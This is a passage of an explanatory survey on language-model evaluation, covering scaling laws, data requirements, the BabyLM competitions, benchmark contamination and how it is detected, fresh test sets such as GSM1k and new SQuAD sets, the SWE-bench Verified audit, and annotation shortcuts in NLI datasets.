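In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues measured learning curves for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They shuffled each dataset, took samples that roughly doubled in size, and searched for the best model size for each sample. Earlier theory had mostly predicted that error would fall as a power of dataset size, with an exponent of 0.5 or 1, but the observed exponents usually lay between 0.07 and 0.35. The exponent was about 0.13 for translation error and about 0.07 for the loss of word-level language models.

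The study describes three stages of a learning curve. With very little data, a model can only guess. With more data, it enters the power-law stage, and eventually its score levels off because of ambiguous items and wrong labels. None of the real tasks in the study had reached the last stage.

Better designs lowered the curves without making them steeper. Two different kinds of recurrent network had almost the same exponent on word prediction. For a model that predicted single characters, switching to a better training algorithm cut the loss by about 5% at every sample size. With an exponent of 0.095, getting the same reduction from more data would take about 1.7 times as much. If curves for different designs always ran parallel, a comparison on a small sample would predict the ranking on a large one. Hestness and colleagues tested only a few designs for each task, so the pattern was promising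 but not established.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained a large transformer, the type of network used in BERT and GPT, on samples of 22 million to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They ended each run when the test loss stopped falling. The loss was proportional to 1/D^0.095, where D is the number of tokens in the sample, so doubling the data cut the loss by about 6%, and halving the loss would have taken nearly 1,500 times the data. They saw no sign of levelling off but noted that the curve must flatten eventually because text is partly unpredictable.

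Hoffmann and colleagues added the floor to their formula, which also has an extra term, A/N^a, for the loss due to a limited number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers in a network). They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Their main conclusion was that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. For ten times as much computation, they recommended multiplying both parameters and data by about 3.2, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had recommended 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the data.

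Part of the disagreement came from how the two groups measured learning curves. Developers normally lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the model, near the end of a training run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models. Midway through a long run, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is worse than a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached by that point. A curve taken from one long run can therefore differ from one built from separate complete runs.

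Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, then checked Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted numbers. They recovered 245 data points from a published graph by converting the position and colour of each dot into model size, computing budget and loss. After excluding five outliers, they found a loss floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69 and a data exponent of 0.37 instead of 0.28. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding the original exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 added further error, inflating the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

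The table shows what the unrounded versions of both fits imply for a model so large that its size no longer limits it.

| Training tokens | Reducible loss, Hoffmann and colleagues | Total | Reducible loss, Besiroglu and colleagues | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 billion | 0.58 | 2.27 | 0.46 | 2.28 |
| 100 billion | 0.30 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 2.01 |
| 1 trillion | 0.16 | 1.85 | 0.09 | 1.90 |
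| 10 trillion | 0.08 | 1.77 | 0.04 | 1.85 |

The two fits give nearly the same total loss at 10 and 100 billion tokens, which are within the range of the experiments, but they diverge beyond that range. The split between floor and reducible loss is much less certain than the total. At a trillion tokens, the reducible loss is almost twice as large in one fit as in the other.

The table also shows that Kaplan's exponent looks so small because it describes the whole loss, including the floor that more data cannot remove. In the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the total loss falls from 2.41 to 2.07 between 5 and 50 billion tokens. A formula with no floor would need an exponent of about 0.07 to match that fall, even though the reducible part shrinks with an exponent of 0.37. Exponents from formulas with and without a floor are therefore not directly comparable.

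Later work supports the general shape of the curve more than any particular set of numbers. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to a different web corpus, using one exponent for both model size and data, and got 0.35. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that Hoffmann's formula describes the original runs well when fitted to all of them. When fitted only to the lower-compute runs, the formula forecast the higher-compute ones poorly across a 50-fold gap in compute, and the forecasts got worse as the gap widened.

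### Which abilities need billions of words

A single loss curve averages over everything a model learns from text. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) plots separate curves for different abilities. It compares the standard RoBERTa model, pretrained on about 30 billion words, with versions pretrained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words.

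One test was BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 sentence pairs that differ by one edit, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps" (an invented example). A model is right when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Most of the improvement came between 1 million and 100 million words of training data. At 100 million, the models were within 9 points of human accuracy, and the remaining data raised their accuracy by only 6 points. The models needed about 10 million words to learn subject-verb agreement and closer to 100 million to learn the rules for questions with words such as "who" and "what". Even at 30 billion words, they had not learned some contrasts involving quantifiers.

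Zhang and colleagues also trained small classifiers to recover features such as parts of speech and grammatical roles from the models' internal states. They estimated that 90% of the possible improvement came with fewer than 20 million words.

Scores on five SuperGLUE tasks followed a very different curve. Most improved fastest after 1 billion words of training data, and almost none had clearly begun to level off at 30 billion. A pronoun test that requires everyday knowledge also improved noticeably only between 1 billion and 30 billion words. Zhang and colleagues conclude that grammar is probably necessary for such tasks, but that other knowledge accounts for most of the recent gains.

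The evidence is weakest for the largest training set. Only one model was trained on more than a billion words, and its corpus added news and general web pages to the encyclopedia articles and books in the smaller corpora. Some of the late improvement may therefore come from the new kinds of text. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) suggests another possible cause. In its experiments, RoBERTa learned to represent linguistic features with less data, but began to prefer them over superficial patterns only somewhere between 1 and 30 billion words.

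### Corpus sizes and what a leaderboard can compare

Linzen estimated the size of the pretraining corpora for the models that led the leaderboards in 2018 and 2019. Where developers gave only a size in gigabytes, he converted it to words by assuming 4.7 characters per word plus a space. The last column follows from his figures.

| Learner | Words | Multiple of 100 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person before adulthood | Under 100 million | Under 1 |
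| BERT (October 2018) | 3.3 billion | 33 |
| XLNet (June 2019) | 13 billion | 130 |
| RoBERTa (July 2019) | 28 billion | 280 |
| T5 (October 2019) | 130 billion | 1,300 |

The human figure is rough. Linzen cites recordings of an American professor's child, who heard or spoke about 8 million words in 15 months, or about 115 million over 18 years at that rate. He also cites an estimate of 3 million words a year for children in poorer families, or 54 million over the same period. This uncertainty of about a factor of two matters little given the size of T5's corpus. By 2026 the gap had widened further. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes trillions of words as typical for current models.

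The power law quantifies Linzen's objection to leaderboards that ignore corpus size. Suppose design Y is the better learner, with a reducible loss 20% lower than design X's when both train on the same corpus. Now suppose X trains on 130 billion words and Y on 3.3 billion, a ratio of 39. The extra data makes X's reducible loss 2.8 times smaller if b = 0.28, and 3.9 times smaller if b = 0.37. X therefore ends up with a much lower reducible loss than Y, and if benchmark scores follow loss, it also ranks higher on the leaderboard. To match X, Y would need a reducible loss at least 64% lower than X's at equal data.

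To find out which of two designs learns better, a researcher needs to train both on the same corpus, preferably at several corpus sizes. If their learning curves aren't parallel, they can cross, so the design that scores higher with 10 million words of training data may score lower with 10 billion.

### Online codelength

Yogatama and colleagues propose online codelength, a measure that turns a learning curve into a single number. In their explanation, Alice has a set of questions and their correct labels, and Bob has only the questions. Alice wants to send Bob the labels using as few bits as possible. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a model, its starting state and its training procedure.

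Alice sends the first batch of labels without using the model, which takes log₂ K bits per label when there are K equally likely labels. Alice and Bob then train identical copies of the model on that batch. Alice uses the model's predictions to send the next batch with a shorter code, because a label with predicted probability p takes −log₂ p bits. They train on that batch too, and continue until Bob has every label. The codelength is the total number of bits sent.

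A hypothetical dataset has 400 examples, each with two possible labels, in four batches of 100. For simplicity, we assume the model gives the correct label the same probability for every example in a batch.

| Batch | Fast learner: probability of correct label | Bits | Slow learner: probability of correct label | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 (no model yet) | 100 | 0.50 (no model yet) | 100 |
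| 2 | 0.80 | 32 | 0.55 | 86 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 15 | 0.70 | 51 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 15 | 0.92 | 12 |
| Total | | 163 | | 250 |

(The totals come from unrounded values.) The slow learner predicts the last batch slightly better, so it might score higher on a test given at the end, but its codelength is about one and a half times the other learner's. Pure guessing would give a codelength of 400 bits.

Each batch adds the model's loss at that point in training to the codelength, so the codelength is close to the area under the learning curve. It depends on the order of the examples. It also leaves out the number of parameters and the amount of computation, as Yogatama and colleagues acknowledge. It is further limited for Linzen's purpose because it counts only from the first labelled example, which leaves out BERT's 3.3 billion words of pretraining. The codelength therefore measures how quickly a pretrained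 model picks up a task, but is little evidence of how efficiently the model learned the language.

### The BabyLM competitions

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, limits the amount of pretraining text instead. Linzen is one of its organisers, and the rules resemble his proposal for a standard corpus of moderate size. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words in the Strict track and at most 10 million in the Strict-Small track. The organisers supply a corpus made largely of speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles and simplified Wikipedia articles, but entrants may assemble their own within the same word limit.

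Limiting the size of the training text was not enough, because in 2024 models improved with more passes over the same text, which favoured teams with more computing power. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a new cap on the total number of words a model sees in training, counting repeats. The cap is 100 million words for the Strict-Small track and 1 billion for the other tracks, which in most cases allows about ten passes.

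Changes to the model and its training objective did best in the 2025 results. Curriculum learning, which presents the text in a planned order, such as easy material first, was the most popular strategy but not among the most effective. Winners included a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and a diffusion model, which learns to restore partly blanked-out text. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the best Strict-Small entry on language tasks was a model that fills in hidden words, as BERT does, and adjusts which words to hide as it learns.

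The competition has also tested the objection that children learn from more than text, by letting entrants train on captioned pictures or have their model interact with a larger one. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, report that no picture-trained entry in 2025 beat the organisers' baseline models, and that no interactive entry beat the best text-only ones. Few teams tried either approach, so this is weak evidence that pictures and conversation cannot help.

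The fourth edition adds a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese together, and its workshop is scheduled for late October 2026. A separate competition for Chinese finished earlier in the year. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports 28 models from 18 teams. The top two overall were encoder-only models, like BERT, and the third was a decoder-only model, like GPT. Encoder-only designs thus remain competitive on small corpora, although developers of large chatbots generally use decoder-only ones. The best design may depend on the amount of data, but the competition did not test the same designs on a large corpus.

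BabyLM models still depend on fine-tuning. Charpentier and colleagues looked into replacing it with prompting, but found that models trained on so little text don't learn reliably from examples in a prompt. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists seven fine-tuning tasks in the 2026 evaluation, including MultiNLI, so in-distribution scores in the strict sense remain part of the competition.

### Why smooth loss curves need not give smooth accuracy curves

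The formulas above forecast loss. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) defines a scaling law as a relation between a model family's parameters and training tokens and its expected loss, usually with the model design and data source held fixed. But benchmarks mostly score accuracy, which can change in almost any pattern as loss steadily falls.

The scoring rule is one reason. Suppose the correct answer to each question is ten tokens long, and only an exact match counts. If the average loss on those tokens is L, the model produces the whole answer with probability e^(−10L). The table uses b = 0.28 and, because the answers are unambiguous, a loss floor of zero.

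| Training data | Loss per answer token | Typical probability of each correct token | Exact match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 × | 0.80 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 12 × | 0.40 | 67% | 2% |
| 140 × | 0.20 | 82% | 14% |
| 1,700 × | 0.10 | 90% | 37% |
| 20,000 × | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

The loss halves at every step, but exact match stays near zero in the first two rows and then climbs steeply. A researcher with only those two models might conclude that the method doesn't work. A score that gave partial credit for each correct token would have shown steady progress from the start.

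Loss and accuracy can also diverge on multiple-choice questions because accuracy depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and the three wrong ones 25%, 25% and 20%. It gets the question right. Further training might raise the right answer to 35% and one of the wrong ones to 40%. The loss on the right answer would be lower, but the model would now get the question wrong.

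The average loss over a corpus can also hide progress on a rare skill. If one token in 10,000 depends on the skill, a large improvement of 2 nats on those tokens lowers the overall loss by only 0.0002. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that the loss varies by about 0.02 between training runs with different random starting points, a hundred times as much.

Measured exponents also depend on the scoring rule. Hestness and colleagues found that the error rate of one family of image classifiers fell as a power law as the training set grew, with an exponent of 0.31 when only the model's first guess counted and 0.49 when any of its top five guesses could be right. With fewer than about 25 images per class, both scores stayed close to random guessing.

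Small differences in loss can accompany large differences in accuracy. Hoffmann and colleagues compared two models trained with the same computing budget: Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The two published fits predict that Chinchilla's loss should be only 0.03 to 0.05 nats (1 to 2%) lower than Gopher's. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

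To forecast a benchmark score, a developer therefore needs a second curve that maps loss to accuracy, fitted separately for each benchmark and scoring rule. Any error in the loss forecast carries over into the score forecast. If all the models measured so far score near chance, the developer has almost no information about where the curve will begin to rise.

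## New test sets: whether scores hold on freshly collected questions

One way to check a benchmark score is to write more questions by the original procedure and run existing models on them without retraining. Drawing the new questions from the original source tests for overfitting to the old test set, while drawing them from another source tests robustness to that source. Both tests assume that the new questions are no harder than the old ones, which is the hardest part to ensure.

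### Four new test sets for SQuAD

Miller and colleagues ran both kinds of test on SQuAD. By 2020 researchers had competed on it for nearly four years, long enough for adaptive overfitting to build up. The leaderboard also required entrants to upload working software, so Miller and colleagues could run more than 100 models exactly as submitted.

The fresh sample used 48 new articles from the same list of 10,000 Wikipedia pages, with the text as it stood in mid-2016, when SQuAD came out. The other three test sets used New York Times articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. All the passages matched SQuAD's in length. Crowdworkers wrote the questions with the original interface and instructions, for the original pay adjusted for inflation. Two details differed: the platform used to manage the original workers no longer existed, and each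 worker wrote questions for at most five paragraphs instead of a whole article.

The graduate students and postdocs in the group also took the test. Each practised on 500 training questions, compared their answers with the official ones, and then answered about 1,000 questions from each set. This practice partly addresses Linzen's complaint that human annotators get only brief instructions. They averaged 95.1 F1 on the original development questions, level with XLNet, the best model, and above the 86.8 of SQuAD's crowdworkers.

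The table shows the drop in F1 from the original SQuAD. The slope and R² come from a straight line fitted to the models' old and new scores. R² is the share of the variation in new scores that the line accounts for.

| New test set | Questions | Average drop, models | Drop, humans | Slope | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 7,938 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 10,065 | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
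| Reddit | 9,803 | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon | 9,885 | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

On the new Wikipedia questions, 95% of the models scored within 2.7 points of their old result. The slope of 0.92 means that a model 10 points ahead on the old test was about 9 points ahead on the new one. Slightly messier questions are a better explanation than mild adaptive overfitting, which could also produce such a slope because the highest scorers were mostly later models. XLNet lost 2.7 points and an older network called BiDAF lost only 0.7, but the human testers, who had never tuned anything to the leaderboard, also lost 2.7. When Miller and colleagues removed malformed questions and answers by hand, the models' scores rose by 0.9 points on average. The line also stayed straight, whereas serious overfitting would have bent it, because the newest models would have kept improving on the old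 test but not on the new one.

The same models lost 14.0 points on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews, so their close match on fresh Wikipedia questions did not indicate how they would handle product reviews. Human testers lost 2.9 and 3.0 points on these two sources, but they had already lost 2.7 on new Wikipedia questions, so the change of source accounted for only 0.2 or 0.3 points.

### Whether the new questions were harder

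Comparisons between existing datasets usually change several things at once. Human F1 differs by about 10 points between SQuAD and NewsQA, a question-answering dataset with its own workers and procedure, so a model's drop from one to the other could come from the text, the questions or the answer format. Miller and colleagues changed only the source text and kept the workers' instructions, the interface and the clean-up rules fixed. On the new Wikipedia set, which serves as the control, repeating the procedure lowers a model's score by about 1.5 points, so about 16 of the 17.4 points lost on the Amazon set can be attributed to the change of text.

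People may still ask harder questions about some texts than about others. To check this, Miller and colleagues sorted the questions by type of answer, such as a number, a person or a descriptive phrase, and measured each model's F1 on each type in the original data. They then recalculated the average using the mix of types in the new set. If a larger share of difficult types explained the lower Reddit scores, this average would have fallen by about the 14.0 points they observed, but it fell by only 2 to 3. The same calculation predicted a drop of 1.9 points from differences in sentence structure between question and passage, and almost no drop from the kind of reasoning required. Removing bad questions from the Amazon set did not help the models either. The human scores are too high for the Amazon questions to be mostly unanswerable, but nobody has identified why reviews are so much harder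 for the models.

Models with higher SQuAD scores lost fewer points on the new test sets. On Amazon reviews, BiDAF fell by 21.0 points and the large version of BERT by 11.9. Part of this pattern comes from the ceiling at 100, since a model near the top of SQuAD has little room to improve there but much more on the reviews. On a scale that stretches differences near 0 and 100, the slope of Amazon scores against SQuAD scores falls from 1.36 to 0.95.

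The trend also has exceptions. XLNet scored 95.1 on SQuAD and 81.7 on the Amazon test set, while a variant called XLNet-123 scored 94.9 and 85.7. Choosing between the two by SQuAD score would have meant picking XLNet, the less robust model. XLNet lost nearly 10 points even on the New York Times test set, where most models lost few.

Three models were outliers in a comparison of scores on SQuAD's public development questions and its secret test. Their developers had trained them on the development questions, which inflated their scores on those questions. This small-scale contamination was easy to catch because the test answers were secret. Models that learn from web text can be trained on a published test set by accident, and their developers may not know.

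### GSM1k: new problems for models trained on web text

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. One problem is to work out how many pages a man writes in a year if he sends a three-page letter to two friends twice a week. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style. The human writers were not allowed to use language models. Each saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one with a set number of solution steps. Other workers solved every problem independently, and the team discarded any problem whose answers differed. Writing, checking and the experiments on difficulty cost about $180,000, or roughly $150 per problem, compared with about 13 cents per question for SQuAD.

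Three checks suggest that GSM8K and GSM1k are about equally hard. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, volunteers solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets. This last check is weaker evidence because both models solve so few problems that their scores would barely differ even if one set were harder.

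The worst models scored about 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of mid-2024, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. A pattern across a family is better evidence than a single model's gap, because chance in the selection of the 1,205 problems can move the score of a model with 80% accuracy by about 2.3 points in either direction.

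Even the models with large drops could do much of the arithmetic. Phi-2's GSM8K score overstated its ability, since it scored 6 points lower on the new problems, but it still solved over half of them, about as many as a model with 25 times its parameters.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether contamination explained the drops. A model usually assigns higher probability to text it has trained on, so they measured the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K test questions. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to lose more on GSM1k, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Two versions of Mixtral-8x22b assigned the lowest and highest probabilities of all, yet their scores fell by about the same amount. The Llemma models, whose public training data contains a few GSM8K problems, assigned the test set very high probability but lost almost nothing. Another model assigned the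 questions fairly low probability but had one of the largest drops. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scored each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this scoring model passed on information about the right solutions.

Developers can also overfit without any leak, by collecting training problems that resemble the benchmark or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it (adaptive overfitting). GSM1k can show the total effect of these practices but not how much each contributes.

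A small gap doesn't prove that the training data was clean either. A model that can solve 97% of such problems without having seen them can gain at most three points from memorising the answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards this explanation for the leading models, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it would be odd if Mistral had cleaned the data for that model alone.

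GSM1k's creators kept it private at first and promised to release it by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95% on it. Keeping a test set private doesn't fully protect it, because testing a commercial model through its online service sends the questions to the model's developer. A private set also loses its value as a fresh test once its owners publish it.

### How contamination raises a score

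In the simplest case, the model reproduces a solution it has memorised. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, pretrained small models on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems that require a written solution. With 10 copies or fewer, the models did about as badly as models trained without the test set. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped. The gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised the text without learning any mathematics from it.

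These thresholds probably don't apply to commercial models. The largest model in the experiment had 344 million parameters, and 100 copies of the test made up about 2% of its training text, far more than would get there by accident. Larger models also gained more from the same number of copies. Prediction loss was much more sensitive to the copies than accuracy was. A single copy brought almost every model's loss on the test set below the estimated floor for clean training data.

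A long memorised solution is fragile, because one wrong word can stop the model from reproducing the rest. Schaeffer and colleagues compared always choosing the most probable next word with sampling words according to their probabilities. Sampling roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. The same test item can therefore inflate a score greatly when the model always chooses the most probable word and hardly at all when it samples.

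Finding test answers in a model's training data doesn't establish how much they raised its score. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured this effect directly with 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four options. An arbitrary private rule decided which option was right, so nobody could work it out from the task. Singh fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks, and compared the copies on every task. A model without the answers was right about 25% of the time, as expected from guessing. Training on the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and programming language. The models still got most of the tasks wrong, although each answer had appeared 64 times in training.

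In Singh's experiment the gain survived rewording, unlike the gain on MATH. This is probably because Singh's models had learned a short fact linking a task's identifier to its answer, which still applied when the wording changed, while the MATH models had learned long passages of text.

A training set can also contain a test problem in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such duplicates in the published training data of the model Olmo 3, searching 1% of its pretraining text and all of its later training data. Every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems they took from the programming contest site CodeForces. A language model identified the duplicates, and hand checks suggested that it missed more than it wrongly included.

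Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the problems in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points both on that half and on the other half, which had no duplicates in the fine-tuning data. When they diluted the duplicates to about 4 in 10,000 training examples, the rate they estimated for real training data, accuracy on the other half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Accuracy did not improve on most related benchmarks. For MuSR, though, this comparison is weak because the related test was so hard that Olmo 3 scored 28%, close to the 24% expected from guessing.

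This result shows a limit of fresh test sets. Scores on newly written MuSR problems would presumably rise too, so the old and new scores would match and the model would appear free of overfitting. The match would be correct in the strict in-distribution sense, since the model really had become better at problems of that kind, but it would still mislead a reader who took the score as a measure of reasoning in general.

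### Detecting contamination

A developer with access to the training data can search it for test items and remove them. The usual filters look for shared strings, such as 13 consecutive words. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published filters to the duplicates they had found. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them, and all the filters together removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. Filters can also miss exact copies. Olmo 3's training data contained at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark on which the model's developers had reported results. The developers have since corrected this.

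Outsiders usually have only the model, but they can give it some test questions and see whether it continues with others. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) applies this method to four base models, meaning models released before instruction training. Each prompt contained a few solved examples and one test question, and the model kept writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other test items word for word with their official answers. Across many prompts, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of Python problems, and 80% of GSM8K's test set. In one HumanEval problem, it copied the misspelling "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and under 1% of GSM8K.

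A model that recites test items word for word without being shown them has almost certainly been exposed to them before, but the effect on its score is harder to estimate. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* marks every recited item wrong, which lowers ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moves it from first to last of the four. This deliberately harsh adjustment takes the model from 100% to under 4% on HumanEval, though it could presumably have solved many of those problems without having seen them. The adjusted score gives the share of items the model got right and did not recite, which may be far below what it would have scored if it had not been trained on the test items.

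A model can benefit from seeing test questions in training without reciting them, so researchers have also developed statistical tests to detect such exposure. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three of these tests on models whose training data is known. One experiment used 2,000 documents at a time, about the size of a benchmark. Half of its 32 verdicts were on training text and half on held-out text, so guessing would get about 16 right.

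| Method | What it takes as a sign of training on the data | Correct verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLM Dataset Inference | The model finds the items more predictable than unseen items from the same source | 28 of 32 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | The same, with machine-written text in place of the unseen items | 12 of 32 |
| CoDeC | Showing the model another item from the dataset does not make an item more predictable | 16 of 32 |

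LLM Dataset Inference did well here because the researchers had matching text that the model had certainly not been trained on. Such text rarely exists for public benchmarks. If the reference items differ in style or difficulty, that difference alone may make one set more predictable to the model and produce a false positive for contamination. Machine-written references avoid the need for unseen items, but 2,000 documents were too few to train a convincing generator. CoDeC flagged all 32 cases because it detects familiarity with a kind of text, and held-out text from the same source looks just as familiar.

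Zarzecki and colleagues tested 25 models and got the right result in 201 of 335 cases overall, or 60%. The contamination tests may do even worse on models that reason at length before answering. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that later reinforcement learning can conceal the traces of earlier training on test items. It also finds that advanced reasoning models trained on test items with worked reasoning show little detectable evidence of that training.

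### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, is a prominent case of contamination and faulty questions occurring together. It contains 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 public Python projects, and a model must change the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI released this version in August 2024 after engineers screened the problems, and its scores became standard in model announcements. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting those scores.

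The company's engineers had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They judged 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, to have serious faults. Some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features that it did not specify. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%. The best reported result was already 80.9%.

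Some of the remaining progress could therefore come from information about what the hidden tests check. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve as written. One required a parameter called edit_only, which the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that this parameter had appeared in a later version of the software. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models from different companies, over up to 15 turns per problem, to test for memorized content. All three reproduced the official fix or exact wording from the description for at least some problems. GPT-5 was given the answers and could have leaked them in its questions, so a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

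OpenAI has an interest in which benchmarks its competitors report, but its examples are specific enough for others to check, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The audit doesn't measure how many points contamination added to any model's score. Measuring that would take a new set of equally difficult problems from the same projects, with tests that accept every correct solution. OpenAI initially recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. In a later audit, it estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

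## Diagnostic tests: whether models rely on shortcuts

New questions written with a benchmark's original procedure usually contain the same shortcuts, so a model that relies on them can score as well on a fresh test set as on the old one. Diagnostic tests check for these shortcuts directly. Researchers hide part of each item and see whether a classifier can still answer, build items on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer, or edit an item slightly so that its correct answer changes.

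### Hiding the premise

A natural language inference (NLI) label describes the relation between a premise and a hypothesis, so a model should not be able to predict it from the hypothesis alone. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses of SNLI and MultiNLI without their premises. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, about twice the 34.3% scored by always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI it reached 53.9% on the matched items and 52.3% on the mismatched ones, against a baseline of about 35%.

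One SNLI hypothesis reads "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". Most people would correctly guess, without seeing the premise, that the label is contradiction. The premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten NLI datasets with a neural network. The network beat the majority baseline on six of them. The margin was widest on SNLI (69.0% against 34.3%) and about 20 points on MultiNLI, the two datasets in which crowdworkers wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label. On the other four, the network gave the most common label every time. Those four were also the smallest, with 10,000 examples or fewer, so the network may have missed a pattern because it had too little data.

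Automatically generated examples can also contain shortcuts. In one of the six datasets, a program created non-entailed hypotheses by replacing a word with an unsuitable one, which turned "That is the way the system works" into "That is the way the system creations". A classifier can reject that sentence for its grammar alone. Another dataset contains hypotheses such as "The judge was aware of the dismissing", and the network scored 86.6% on it, above the best published result of 80.6% for models that saw both sentences. General knowledge may have helped, since people are usually aware of what they are doing. Poliak and colleagues accept that such knowledge can be a fair part of understanding language, though NLI is supposed to test whether a model can compare two sentences.

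### From the instruction to the label

The word "not" became a clue to the contradiction label because SNLI's workers had to write a caption that was definitely false of each photo. A quick way to do this is to deny something in the original caption, using words such as "not", "no" and "nobody". These new captions were labelled contradiction, so across hundreds of thousands of sentences, negation words became concentrated under that label in both the training and test data. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) reported in *HypoNLI* that 99.7% of the hypotheses containing "Nobody" in SNLI's training data were labelled contradiction, as were 95.8% of those beginning with "No".

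The other two labels have their own clues, and some probably come from the dog example in SNLI's instructions. Its true caption was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly tied to entailment in the dataset. Its possibly true caption added a purpose, "to catch a stick", and purpose clauses became common in neutral hypotheses. The word "cat" is a clue for contradiction, probably because many photos show dogs. Length also helps a classifier, because workers often made entailed sentences by cutting words from the caption and neutral ones by adding detail.

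Each of the five words most strongly tied to contradiction in SNLI occurs in at most 3.2% of the contradiction hypotheses, so the classifier must combine many small clues. This makes the problem hard to fix after the dataset is built. If researchers deleted every contradiction containing "no", most of the remaining sentences with "no" would be entailed or neutral, so the word would become a clue to those labels instead. Gururangan and colleagues point out that a dataset can be unbalanced even when every example in it is correct.

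Similar clues exist in other tasks. In a story-completion test described by Poliak and colleagues, a model has to choose the better of two endings to a four-sentence story. A classifier that used only the style of the endings matched the best systems of its time.

### Whether trained models use the clues

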